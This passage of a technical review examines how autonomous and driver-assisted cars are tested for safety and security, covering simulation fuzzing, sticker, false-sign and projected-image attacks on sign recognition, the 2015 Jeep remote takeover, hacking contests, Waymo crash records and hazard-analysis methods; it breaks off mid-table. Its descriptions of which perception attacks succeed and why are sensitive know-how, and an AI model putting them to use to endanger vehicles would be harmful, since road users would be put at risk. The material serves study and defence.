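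Jing's doctoral thesis, *Towards Enhancing Security and Safety in Modern Vehicles* (2025), focused on Apollo's controller, which is meant to make the car follow the planned path. In 100 rounds, Jing's search found 46 violations, while DriveFuzz found three. One defect can cause many violations, so the number of bugs is more informative. Jing identified 14 new bugs, which Apollo's developers acknowledged and addressed.

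A search deliberately concentrates on bad scenarios, so 46 violations in 100 rounds does not mean that Apollo fails on 46% of ordinary drives. To estimate an accident rate, engineers would also need to know how often each scenario occurs in traffic.

Much of the evidence also comes from the same software, Apollo. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites Apollo's prominence, its commercial use and the number of earlier studies on it as reasons for choosing it. The experiments used four types of scenario, on straight roads and at junctions, that earlier researchers had tested extensively. Results from open-source programs may not carry over to the proprietary software in a commercial taxi.

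In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review carried out with people who test automated driving in industry, participants found evolutionary fuzzing promising. But many of their simulated scenarios came from recorded logs that they could not freely change, and a fuzzer cannot search for more dangerous versions of a drive if it can only replay the original.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers use "adversarial" to describe both searches for difficult cases and people who intend harm. For example, one of DriveFuzz's search strategies, called "adversarial maneuver-based", makes other vehicles cut in or change lanes abruptly, as an impatient driver might.

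Surveys of testing often merge the two meanings. *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues, 2023) includes sudden obstacles, unexpected weather and cyber-attacks under "adversarial testing". *Survey on Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) puts stickers that deceive a sign detector under model testing, which it associates with functional suitability and reliability. It reserves "cybersecurity testing" for networks, phone apps and similar routes into the car. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* lists an attacker's pattern on a traffic sign among the faults that a car can have.

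The difference affects what a successful test means. A safety search chooses the entire scenario, including the weather and the behaviour of every road user. An attacker usually controls only part of it. If a is the attacker's action and e is everything else, a search needs to find only one pair (a, e) that ends in a failure. For an attack, the important quantity is

P(failure | a),

the probability that the action causes a failure across the surroundings in which the attacker might try it.

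Suppose a search finds a crash that requires a parked van, thick fog and a passing cyclist. An attacker could park the van. If fog is present 2% of the time and a cyclist passes 10% of the time, independently of the fog, the van will cause a crash one time in 500. An attacker who waits for fog raises this to one in ten. If the crash needed only the van, it would happen every time. A search could report each of these cases as a single failure, although they pose very different security risks.

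### Do these tests lack a threat model?

When they presented their PASS simulation platform, Shen and colleagues wrote that earlier methods for system-level testing in simulation were "for safety not security" because they had no threat models. They cited four works and concluded that such methods could not readily evaluate attacks and defences.

The criticism applies to the 2019 fault-injection study, which assumed accidental faults, and partly to the 2020 follow-up, even though it included a malicious program. In the follow-up, Jha and colleagues wrote that they "intentionally and explicitly skirt the problem of defining the threat model". They assumed that the attacker already had the driving program's source code and its live camera feed. The 52.6% crash rate therefore applies only after a successful break-in, and they did not estimate how likely a break-in is.

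But a test without a threat model can still be useful for security. One of the four works, by Dreossi and colleagues in 2019, examined systems with machine-learning components. Shen and colleagues cite it as evidence that an object detector's error at long range may not affect emergency braking. That finding helps a security team judge which errors an attacker could exploit.

Scenario search can also include an attacker. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) describes a search for situations in which a planner becomes so cautious that the car can't complete its trip. The attacker may only place ordinary-looking objects, such as cardboard boxes. The search found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities in three planners from open-source driving systems, with no false positives. It also addressed a gap that Shen and colleagues noted in their survey, which appeared two months later. None of the attacks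 they surveyed targeted prediction or planning.

DriveFuzz, published later in 2022, also has a threat model. Its attacker cannot break into the car or falsify sensor data, but can move nearby objects or influence where the car goes. The attacker aims to cause a crash or a traffic violation, or to immobilise the car. The threat model covers access and intent well. Kim and colleagues estimated the difficulty of an attack more roughly, by counting how many properties of a situation the attacker would have to control. They did not consider the attacker's expense or risk of getting caught.

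The knowledge an attacker needs is harder to assess. DriveFuzz works without source code, but it needs a copy of the driving program that can run in a simulator. Anyone can obtain Autoware, but an outsider attacking a taxi company's secret software could use Autoware only as a substitute. A security test should therefore state whether the attacker has the program and whether they can read its source code.

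### When an attacker could cause the same failure

How an attacker could cause an injected fault depends on where the fault is. In the 2019 search, errors in the throttle command were the most common critical faults, at 24%. An attacker would need access to the car's software to produce such an error directly. Another 15% were errors in the object type that the software reported after combining its sensor data. A deceptive object on the road could in principle cause one of these, but the error would have to persist after the sensor data were combined. The search never selected an error in the camera's own object classification, which suggests that deceiving the camera's classifier for a single frame was not enough to create a hazard in those scenarios.

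In scenario search, testers can keep the attacker's action the same and vary everything else. Kim and colleagues did this for 11 bugs that involved nearby objects or road users, changing properties such as colour, vehicle model, movement and weather. Only one property mattered for ten of the bugs, and two mattered for the other. They concluded that an attacker could reliably exploit 28 of the 30 bugs in the driving programs. The two exceptions depended on particular places on the simulated map.

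*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts with one failure and identifies the pattern that caused it, such as two conflicting routes. A language model then proposes changes to the weather, route or road users, and fixed rules turn these into scenarios that DriveFuzz can run. The researchers use simulation and manual review to check whether the original cause is still present. They designed the method to test software updates, but the variants could also show whether a failure depends on conditions outside an attacker's control.

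The figure of 28 out of 30 nevertheless overstates how much these bugs would help an attacker. Nineteen of the 30 depend on the route or location. One left Autoware unable to respond properly to traffic lights anywhere, so the car would be dangerous on an ordinary trip even without an attacker. Four others arose because neither program took evasive action when a vehicle approached from behind or the side. An attacker could also ram a taxi without this bug, or a car with a human driver. A security test should measure how much more harm an attacker can do because of the software's weakness.

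Kim and colleagues also deliberately left some hostile behaviour out of the search. DriveFuzz can't generate a pedestrian who stands still until the car is close and then jumps in front of it, because they wanted to exclude collisions that the car could not have avoided. This is sensible when the aim is to find bugs, but a person who intends harm might behave this way. A security test would have to include such cases and then separate the collisions that no driver could have prevented from those that better software would have avoided.

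## Tests on production cars

Researchers can buy or rent a car and test attacks on it, though they usually cannot read its software. In some tests they place or project something misleading near the car and watch what it displays or does. In penetration tests they look for a way into its computers and networks.

### Altered signs and four cars on sale

Many ordinary cars have traffic-sign recognition, which reads signs with a camera behind the windscreen and displays them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on this function in four car models from popular American-market brands. Earlier studies of such attacks had each tested at most one production model.

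Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that use stickers to hide a real sign from a detector: Robust Physical Perturbations and Seeing Isn't Believing, which also featured in the PASS simulations, and Fooling the Eyes. All three papers had reported transfer, meaning that an attack computed on one neural network could also work on others. The researchers computed each attack on two openly available detectors. None of the inventors had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the inventors. In checks on open detectors, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better.

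One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs and one recognised both, which made five functions to test. Testing each function with three attacks and two detectors gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times on sunny afternoons, driving towards the sign at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the empty roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Without an attack, the cars displayed every sign on every drive.

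| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the production cars |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Seeing Isn't Believing | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Fooling the Eyes | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack worked on all three drives in two of the 30 combinations and had no effect on any drive in the other 28. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published record failed every time, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed production car. Both successful combinations defeated the stop-sign function of the same car, but none of the six attacks worked on its speed-limit function.

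The 6.67% figure is an average over attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. One in five functions was vulnerable, and an attacker who knew which combination to use could have hidden the stop sign from the vulnerable car on every drive.

Neither figure is a good estimate for cars in general. Wang and colleagues calculate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They base this on the total sales of five brands, but they did not test one of the five and named it only to conceal the identity of the other four. They also assume that all of a brand's models use the same system. Three drives per combination is also a small sample, since an attack with a true success rate of 63% would fail all three about 5% of the time (0.37³).

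### How cars remember signs

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory on every trial. The tracker in PASS would have deleted it after two seconds. Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorization, because the car deletes the sign once it has passed a certain place, however long that takes.

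The design is sensible for ordinary driving because a lorry may block the camera's view just before the car reaches a speed-limit sign, and the new limit applies only from the sign onwards. The tested cars displayed a new limit when they were halfway past the sign.

For an attacker, this memory makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to add a false one. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed whenever the car could detect and store it, while a false sign has to deceive the car only once. Suppose an attack never works in the first half of the car's approach and always works in the second half, so its average success rate per frame is 50%. An attack meant to hide a sign would always fail, because the car would store the sign during the first half, but one meant to show a false sign would always succeed, because the car would store it during the second half.

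Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a metric. They divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If f₁ to fₘ are the attack's success rates per frame in these stretches, then

P(real sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

The number of stretches is m = d / (v × t), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to store a sign. With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, an attack would hide a real sign 3% of the time and produce a false one 97% of the time.

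The researchers then measured the three hiding attacks outdoors with printed signs, using the open detectors for which the inventors had designed them, and applied the metric:

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Seeing Isn't Believing | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Fooling the Eyes | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Robust Physical Perturbations hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between five and ten metres. The low success at close range accounts for much of the drop. When the researchers tried the attacks on detectors other than those used to compute them, average success fell from 39.1% per frame to 12.6% with memory.

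For false signs, correcting for memory raises the estimated success rate instead of lowering it. Seeing Isn't Believing also presents a false-sign attack, which succeeded in about a third as many frames as its hiding attack. With memory taken into account, the false-sign attack had an estimated success rate of 87.6%, almost twice that of the hiding attack.

These percentages come from a formula, not from measurements on the production cars. The formula multiplies the probabilities for the stretches as if the stretches were independent. It also treats the share of missed frames in a stretch as the chance that the car fails to store the sign there, although a few good frames might be enough. The researchers also do not know t exactly. The cars could store a sign within one second, the shortest time tested, so the researchers averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second. For Robust Physical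 Perturbations at 35 mph over 30 metres, reducing t from one second to half a second lowers the result from about 20% to 4%.

Memory also cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The car without this memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the one function that two attacks defeated had it. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a possible major factor. The commercial detectors may differ from the open ones in ways that matter more.

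The low test speed probably made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. At 5 mph, a car has 22 seconds to detect and store a sign while covering 50 metres, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph. In PASS, the tracker's memory expired after a fixed time, so lower speeds made the attacks more effective.

Because the car remembers signs it has detected, a defence against a hiding attack only has to restore detection long enough for the car to store the sign once, while a defence against a false sign has to work throughout the approach. A team working on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) faces the same problem without an attacker, for example when the camera briefly picks up a speed-limit sign on a parallel road and the car stores it.

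### False signs and projected images

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs on two production cars from leading brands. They placed images by the road that were meant to look like ordinary pictures to people but like traffic signs to the cars. The aim was to make one car detect a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a warning about children crossing. The researchers drove past ten times in each scenario and cleared the car's sign memory between drives. The false signs appeared on the cars' displays 97% of the time.

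This result fits the prediction that making a car detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one. It does not show how much of the difference is due to memory, because the cars, signs and attack method all differed from those in the hiding tests. An attack counted as a success if an observer in the back seat saw the sign on a display, so the result does not establish that either car would have slowed down. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two cars and two types of sign are a narrow basis for general conclusions.

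Tests published in 2020 examined braking and steering. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues studied images that appeared for only a moment, using a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance camera system. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* reports that in the group's earlier tests, the Tesla braked suddenly for a projected image of a person and followed projected lane markings towards oncoming traffic. The group later inserted a stop sign into a video on a roadside screen. *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a magazine article reprinted by Ben-Gurion University, reports that showing the sign for less than half a second was enough to stop a Tesla with newer hardware.

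The researchers had contacted both companies through their bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting security flaws. By the researchers' account, Mobileye replied that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because its system had seen an image of a road sign and recognised it. The researchers agreed that the problem was not a security vulnerability but considered it a fundamental flaw. Nobody had trained the detectors to distinguish real objects from pictures of them. Under ISO 21448, this would be a functional insufficiency, so Mobileye's reply shows how an attack on perception can fall outside a company's security process.

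Tesla at first declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign function. The researchers replied that the function had not affected the braking for a projected person or the steering towards oncoming traffic. Later in 2020, Tesla told them that Autopilot was a driver-assistance feature meant for an attentive driver with both hands on the wheel. This is a reasonable objection to treating the tests as simulated crashes, since a driver might have corrected the steering. It is less convincing for sudden braking, which can endanger a following car before the driver can react. The researchers also pointed out that many people do not pay full attention while using Autopilot.

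Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the driverless-car company Cruise, argued that these attacks would not have worked on most driverless cars, because lidar measures distance and ignores pictures. This argument is strong for a person projected onto the road, where lidar would measure only a flat surface, but weaker for a stop sign on a screen. Lidar can confirm that the screen is there, but the car still needs its cameras to read it. A stored map would be more useful there. The researchers had not tested any cars with lidar. Nassi warned that a car that ignores everything its other sensors fail to confirm will probably have some accidents.

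### The 2015 Jeep demonstration

In a penetration test, security specialists look for a flaw in something they can reach, such as a wireless connection, and use the flaw to take control of one computer in the car. They then find out which other computers they can reach from there.

The best-known example is from July 2015, when Charlie Miller, then at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security company IOActive remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee. They got in through Uconnect, the car's touchscreen infotainment system. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* describes how they used it to reach other systems, cut the transmission and later disable the brakes. The Jeep ended up in a ditch. Miller said the main advance over their earlier work was that the attack was remote.

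Fiat Chrysler had released a software update a few days before the researchers went public, according to SecurityWeek. The company then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install it. It also made a change on the mobile network that blocked remote access to certain vehicle systems without any action by owners. CERT/CC's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a public vulnerability notice, lists other models affected by the recall, including Ram pickups.

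In a public statement quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *The Ghost in the Car May Be a Hacker* (2015), Fiat Chrysler said that no defect had been found and that the recall was a precaution. But in *Important Safety Recall*, a letter to owners of certain Jeep Grand Cherokees, the company wrote that it had decided there was a safety defect, which it described as a risk of unauthorised access that could lead to a crash. No part had broken and nobody had reported a failure in ordinary driving, yet the company handled the flaw through the same recall system as a faulty brake. The federal safety regulator also opened an investigation into how effective the recall was.

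A flaw in a connected computer, such as the one used in the demonstration, could cause more widespread harm than an altered sign, which affects only the cars that pass it. The flaw may be present in every car with the same software. But it is usually easier to fix than a detector's weakness to altered signs, because the maker can close the route into the car, as Fiat Chrysler did.

The Jeep test shows that an attacker could reach the brakes through the infotainment system. It provides no evidence about automated driving, because the attackers did not need to deceive any perception software.

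### Pwn2Own Automotive

Companies now pay outsiders to find such flaws. In January 2026, the security company Trend Micro held the latest Pwn2Own Automotive, a hacking contest in Tokyo sponsored by Tesla. The company's *Discovering critical vulnerabilities across connected vehicles, EV chargers, and automotive systems* describes the targets as vehicle chargers, infotainment systems, automotive operating systems and other connected devices.

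Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* that contestants demonstrated 76 different zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that had no fix yet, in three days and won $1,047,000. They demonstrated 37 on the first day, 29 on the second and ten on the third. Briefly's *Automotive systems get pwned at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* reports that one team took full control of a Tesla infotainment system by combining two flaws.

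The total of 76 is hard to interpret as a measure of road safety because it depends on the prizes, the list of targets and who entered. It also doesn't show how many of the flaws could affect a moving car. Of the 13 entries that Childs lists for the third day, nine targeted infotainment units and four chargers. Testing an infotainment unit on its own cannot show whether it can send commands to the brakes, as the Jeep's could. A flaw may be serious if it can, but may expose only private data if the maker has separated the two.

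Seven of those 13 entries involved at least one flaw that another contestant had already used or that was already known. This suggests that several teams can find the same flaw independently, and that a criminal could too, which is a reason to fix flaws promptly instead of relying on them staying secret.

### Closed software and disclosure

Outsiders can often show that an attack works on a production car without being able to explain why. Wang and colleagues could not determine why two attacks worked on one car's stop-sign function. They suggest that the maker may have adjusted the detector to reduce false alarms, or may use an older network. They would need access to the software to test these explanations.

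Penetration testers also have trouble judging the consequences of a flaw. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reviews ten published attacks on automotive components from 2008 to 2025, including attacks on keyless entry, in-vehicle communication and vehicle computers. The review assigns no risk values because the makers' damage scenarios and impact ratings are unavailable. An outsider can therefore examine how an attack works, but cannot complete the threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434 as the manufacturer would.

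Researchers normally inform manufacturers before publishing so that the companies can fix a flaw before others exploit it. Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars and agreed not to name the models. Ma and colleagues also did not name the brands they tested. Withholding the names gives a company time to respond, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the test on the same model. It also prevents owners from finding out whether their car is affected, whereas the Jeep's owners received a recall notice.

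Attacks on perception also make it hard to decide whom to inform. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* tested only openly available models, but its findings were sent to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the chip maker OnSemi because these companies appeared to use similar systems. A company that receives such a report still has to check whether its own product has the weakness.

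Even a well-documented result can become outdated when a manufacturer updates the software. Tesla has replaced its driving code since the 2020 projection tests, so those tests do not show whether a current Tesla would brake for the same images. Researchers would have to repeat them after each major update, and a security fix for one version may not carry over to a redesigned one.

The perception tests on production cars also involved only driver assistance, and most of them measured what the car displayed. A driverless taxi has to act on a sign without a driver to catch mistakes, but it may also have lidar and a detailed map. Researchers cannot buy one from a dealer to test it themselves.

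## Records of driverless cars in public service

Driverless taxis carry passengers every day, and operators, regulators and local reporters record some of what happens. These records are much better at showing how often the cars crash than how often somebody interferes with them.

### Crash rates

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's own analysis found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas:

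| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| Injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo calculated the human crash rate from police records, raised it because about a third of injury crashes go unreported, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. These adjustments are sensible, and other researchers can check them because Waymo publishes the data, but the company chose the method and benefits from the result.

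An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, also favours Waymo, though less strongly. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the main result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

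Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two results are compatible, because the institute counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police and used about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. But they show how much the size of the benefit depends on which crashes and years a study includes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the older data may not represent the cars now on the road.

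### What a crash report contains

Waymo takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal safety regulator. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to Level 2 driver assistance as well as to automated driving systems. A company must report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. It must do so within five days if, for example, somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies report many of the less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly.

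The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. This includes impacts in which the automated car touched nothing, as long as its steering or braking allegedly contributed. But if an attack makes a taxi run a stop sign and nobody hits anything, the company does not have to file a crash report. NHTSA can investigate such incidents by other means.

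NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) explains the data from the form used before the current order. The first 41 fields identify the report, the vehicle, its operator and its hardware and software versions, among other details, but none is for a suspected attack. A company could mention a suspicion in the written narrative, but it could also ask NHTSA to keep that narrative confidential.

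A dedicated field would help only if the company recognised the attack. If somebody made a taxi brake hard for a false obstacle and the car behind hit the taxi, the report would describe a front-to-rear crash, a type that accounts for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The taxi's sensor logs might show the false obstacle, but they might not show that somebody had created it.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, because police do not record such vehicles as crashed. If an attacker tricked a Waymo taxi into swerving and two other cars collided as a result, Waymo might have to report the crash under NHTSA's order, but the crash would not affect the 82% figure.

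Crash reports are a poor way to find out how often people attempt attacks, because an attempt appears in them only if it causes a wrong output that leads to a crash.

### Cones, mass orders and vandalism

News reports describe several cases of deliberate interference that required no knowledge of the cars' software. In 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Fortune (2023) reports that, in a video, the group accused the cars of blocking buses and emergency vehicles and told viewers to make sure a car was empty before placing a cone. At the time, state regulators were about to decide whether Waymo and its competitor Cruise could expand their services.

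The protesters wanted to immobilise the cars, not to cause a crash. The cars had no passengers, so the main risk was to people they might delay once stopped, such as an ambulance crew. Researchers have caused similar needless stops with false obstacles in laboratories and simulations.

It is less clear whether the cone was an adversarial input. According to Futurism's *End of the Road*, the cars perceived the cones as traffic obstacles. The software may have mistaken a cone on the bonnet for one standing in the road, which would be a perception error. Or it may have stopped because it correctly detected an object on the car, in which case the protesters took advantage of a cautious rule.

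In July 2025, a software engineer named Riley Walz gathered 50 people at a dead-end street in San Francisco, where they all ordered a Waymo at once. Nobody got in, and each person paid a $5 fee for not showing up. Walz called it a "DDOS", short for distributed denial of service, an attack that floods a service with requests.

SFist (2025) quotes Walz as saying that Waymo disabled rides only within two blocks after the prank, and *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) also describes a shutdown in the immediate area. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) says that Waymo disabled rides until the next morning, which could suggest a citywide shutdown. SFist mentions no injuries. The prank affected the availability of the service, one of the properties examined in a threat analysis, without deceiving any sensor or breaking into any computer.

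Similar disruption can happen without an attacker. Walz compared the prank to the end of a big concert. After fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to be towed. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports no injuries. In December 2025, a power cut left Waymo cars stopped and blocking traffic (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). An operator that learns to clear a street after a concert or a power cut will also be better prepared for a mass order, whatever the motive.

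Vandalism can put passengers at risk even if the driving software works perfectly. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes an incident that left a passenger helpless and in serious danger. A driverless car that always waits for people to move out of its path protects pedestrians, but it might be unable to drive away from attackers as a human driver might. A security test of a driverless taxi should include this situation, even though the detector makes no error.

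The visible cases of interference with driverless cars are not a representative sample of all interference. Bystanders can see and film cones, crowds and vandals, but they would have much more trouble noticing a false satellite signal or an intruder in the systems that manage the fleet or let staff remotely help cars in difficulty. These incidents might become public only if the operator or an investigator disclosed them. An altered sign could stay in place after an incident, but somebody would have to suspect it and examine it.

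### The construction closures of 2026

Some of the best-documented dangerous behaviour involved no attacker. Understanding AI reviewed 45 serious Waymo crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was probably a crash in Austin in which a front wheel came off and the passenger had a minor injury. The failure was mechanical rather than a mistake by the driving software.

California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 because of incidents involving the driving itself. Similar incidents had occurred in May. In one of them, Elliot Slade was travelling along Highway 101 when his car entered a construction zone. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Slade recalls that it went through the cones and then sped up. Police followed the car. Waymo paused freeway rides, made changes, and gradually resumed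 them from late July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on the same highway near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Five days later, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Maxwell's *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (2026).

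California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department on "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

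The published accounts do not identify the technical cause. If the hardware and software worked as designed, this was a functional insufficiency, and the construction closure was the triggering condition. The May 2026 failure, in which a car drove past cones marking a real hazard, was nearly the reverse of the problem in 2023, when cones stopped cars that had no need to stop. Making the software less sensitive to cones to prevent needless stops could make failures like the one in May 2026 more likely.

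The events also show that crash statistics can miss ordinary dangers. A car that enters a closure without hitting anything does not meet NHTSA's definition of a crash. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure could not have revealed problems there.

The problem returned after Waymo's changes, although nobody was trying to get around them. Attackers can adapt to a fix, but investigators should not take a repeated failure as a sign of an attack.

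### The limits of mileage as evidence about attacks

A long record can set a limit on the rate of ordinary failures. If a certain kind of failure never occurred in 271.3 million miles, the statistical rule used earlier for stop signs gives 95% confidence that its true rate is below

3 / 271.3 million ≈ 1 per 90 million miles.

Reimer's point about changing software weakens this estimate, as does expansion to new cities or freeways. An operator can reduce both problems by testing new versions and expanding gradually.

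The same calculation is much less useful for attacks, because the risk also depends on how often people attempt them. If nobody attempted a particular attack during those 271.3 million miles, the record would look the same whether the attack always works or never does. If the attack works half the time and the number of attempts rises from zero to 100 a year, the expected number of successes rises from zero to 50, even though the car hasn't changed.

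The past rate of attempts to disrupt driverless cars is a weak guide to next month's rate, because motive and opportunity can change quickly. The cone protests took place while regulators were considering an expansion of the service, and the mass order needed only one organiser and 50 willing people. A newly published method could also make attempts more common.

A flaw shared by the whole fleet creates another problem. In an invented example, each of 1,000 taxis has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing dangerously on any given day, independently of the others. On average, one taxi would fail every ten days, giving about 183 failures in five years, enough to measure the rate and find common causes.

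If all 1,000 taxis instead failed together on one day in 10,000, the average would be the same, but the chance of no failure in five years would be about 83%. The operator could have an excellent record until the day every car failed. The power cut in San Francisco shows that one event can affect many cars at once, though it left them stationary rather than making them crash.

Even the figure of one day in 10,000 would have no firm basis if there were an attacker, because a person who discovers a flaw in software that every taxi uses can choose when to exploit it. The relevant evidence would then be about how hard the flaw is to find and reach, and whether the operator can contain the damage. More miles of normal driving provide little of that evidence.

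Crash records do put an upper limit on the harm that past interference can have done. Waymo's cars had about 55 injury crashes in 82.4 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area, where protesters and pranksters have targeted them. Those 55 include any injury crash that interference led to, even if nobody noticed the interference, unless Waymo's car touched nothing. Without a count of attempts, however, the total could be low because the cars withstand interference well or because few people have tried to make them crash.

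## Studies that test safety and security together

A car that crashes during an attack test might have crashed on the same road without the attack. Researchers often include a few drives without the attack as a check, but they seldom investigate how reliably the car normally drives. A combined test campaign measures both the car's normal reliability and the effect of the attack, using the same scenarios and the same definition of dangerous driving. Engineers can also consider safety and security together before testing, when they analyse on paper what could go wrong.

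### Adding threats to a hazard analysis

SAHARA, short for security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment, extends the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 to cover threats. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017), a survey of seven joint methods, sets out its steps. Suppose that a false braking command could make the taxi stop hard on a clear road with another car close behind:

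1. Engineers carry out the usual hazard analysis. If they rate severity S2, exposure E4 and controllability C3, the total of 9 gives ASIL C. They also state a safety goal, that the taxi must not brake hard without a reason, and a safe state for it to enter if something goes wrong.
2. They list threats using STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named after its six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Here, an intruder could impersonate the planning computer (spoofing) or alter a genuine command (tampering).
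3. They rate each threat by the resources and know-how it requires and by how critical its effects would be.
4. They combine these ratings into a security level.
5. If a threat's criticality is above 2, it may violate a safety goal, so they include it in the further safety analysis.

The added steps are useful because a measure that works against faults may fail against an intruder. For example, a checksum, a number calculated from a message's contents, exposes most messages that electrical noise has corrupted. But an intruder who writes a false command may be able to calculate a matching checksum.

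The last step depends on criticality alone, so safety engineers will consider a dangerous threat even if few people could currently carry it out. *strideSEA* (2025) criticises SAHARA for rating impact only qualitatively and not leading to recommended security controls. The engineers would learn that the false command deserves attention but would need another method to choose a defence.

*Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) describes a related approach from Bosch, in which engineers derive parts of the threat analysis from a finished hazard analysis.

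### Starting from unsafe commands

SAHARA begins with malfunctions, so it is better suited to analyzing a forged message than a deceptive object by the road. STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) does not require any part to fail. Nancy Leveson developed it because traditional methods treated accidents as chains of failures, according to *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019). Young and Leveson later extended STPA to cover security and called the extension STPA-Sec.

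For the taxi's brakes, engineers would first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent and turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the taxi must not brake hard unless something is in its way". They would then draw a diagram of which parts send commands and which report back. Next, they would consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe, and look for accidental and deliberate causes of each:

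| Braking command | When it is dangerous | Possible accidental cause | Possible deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
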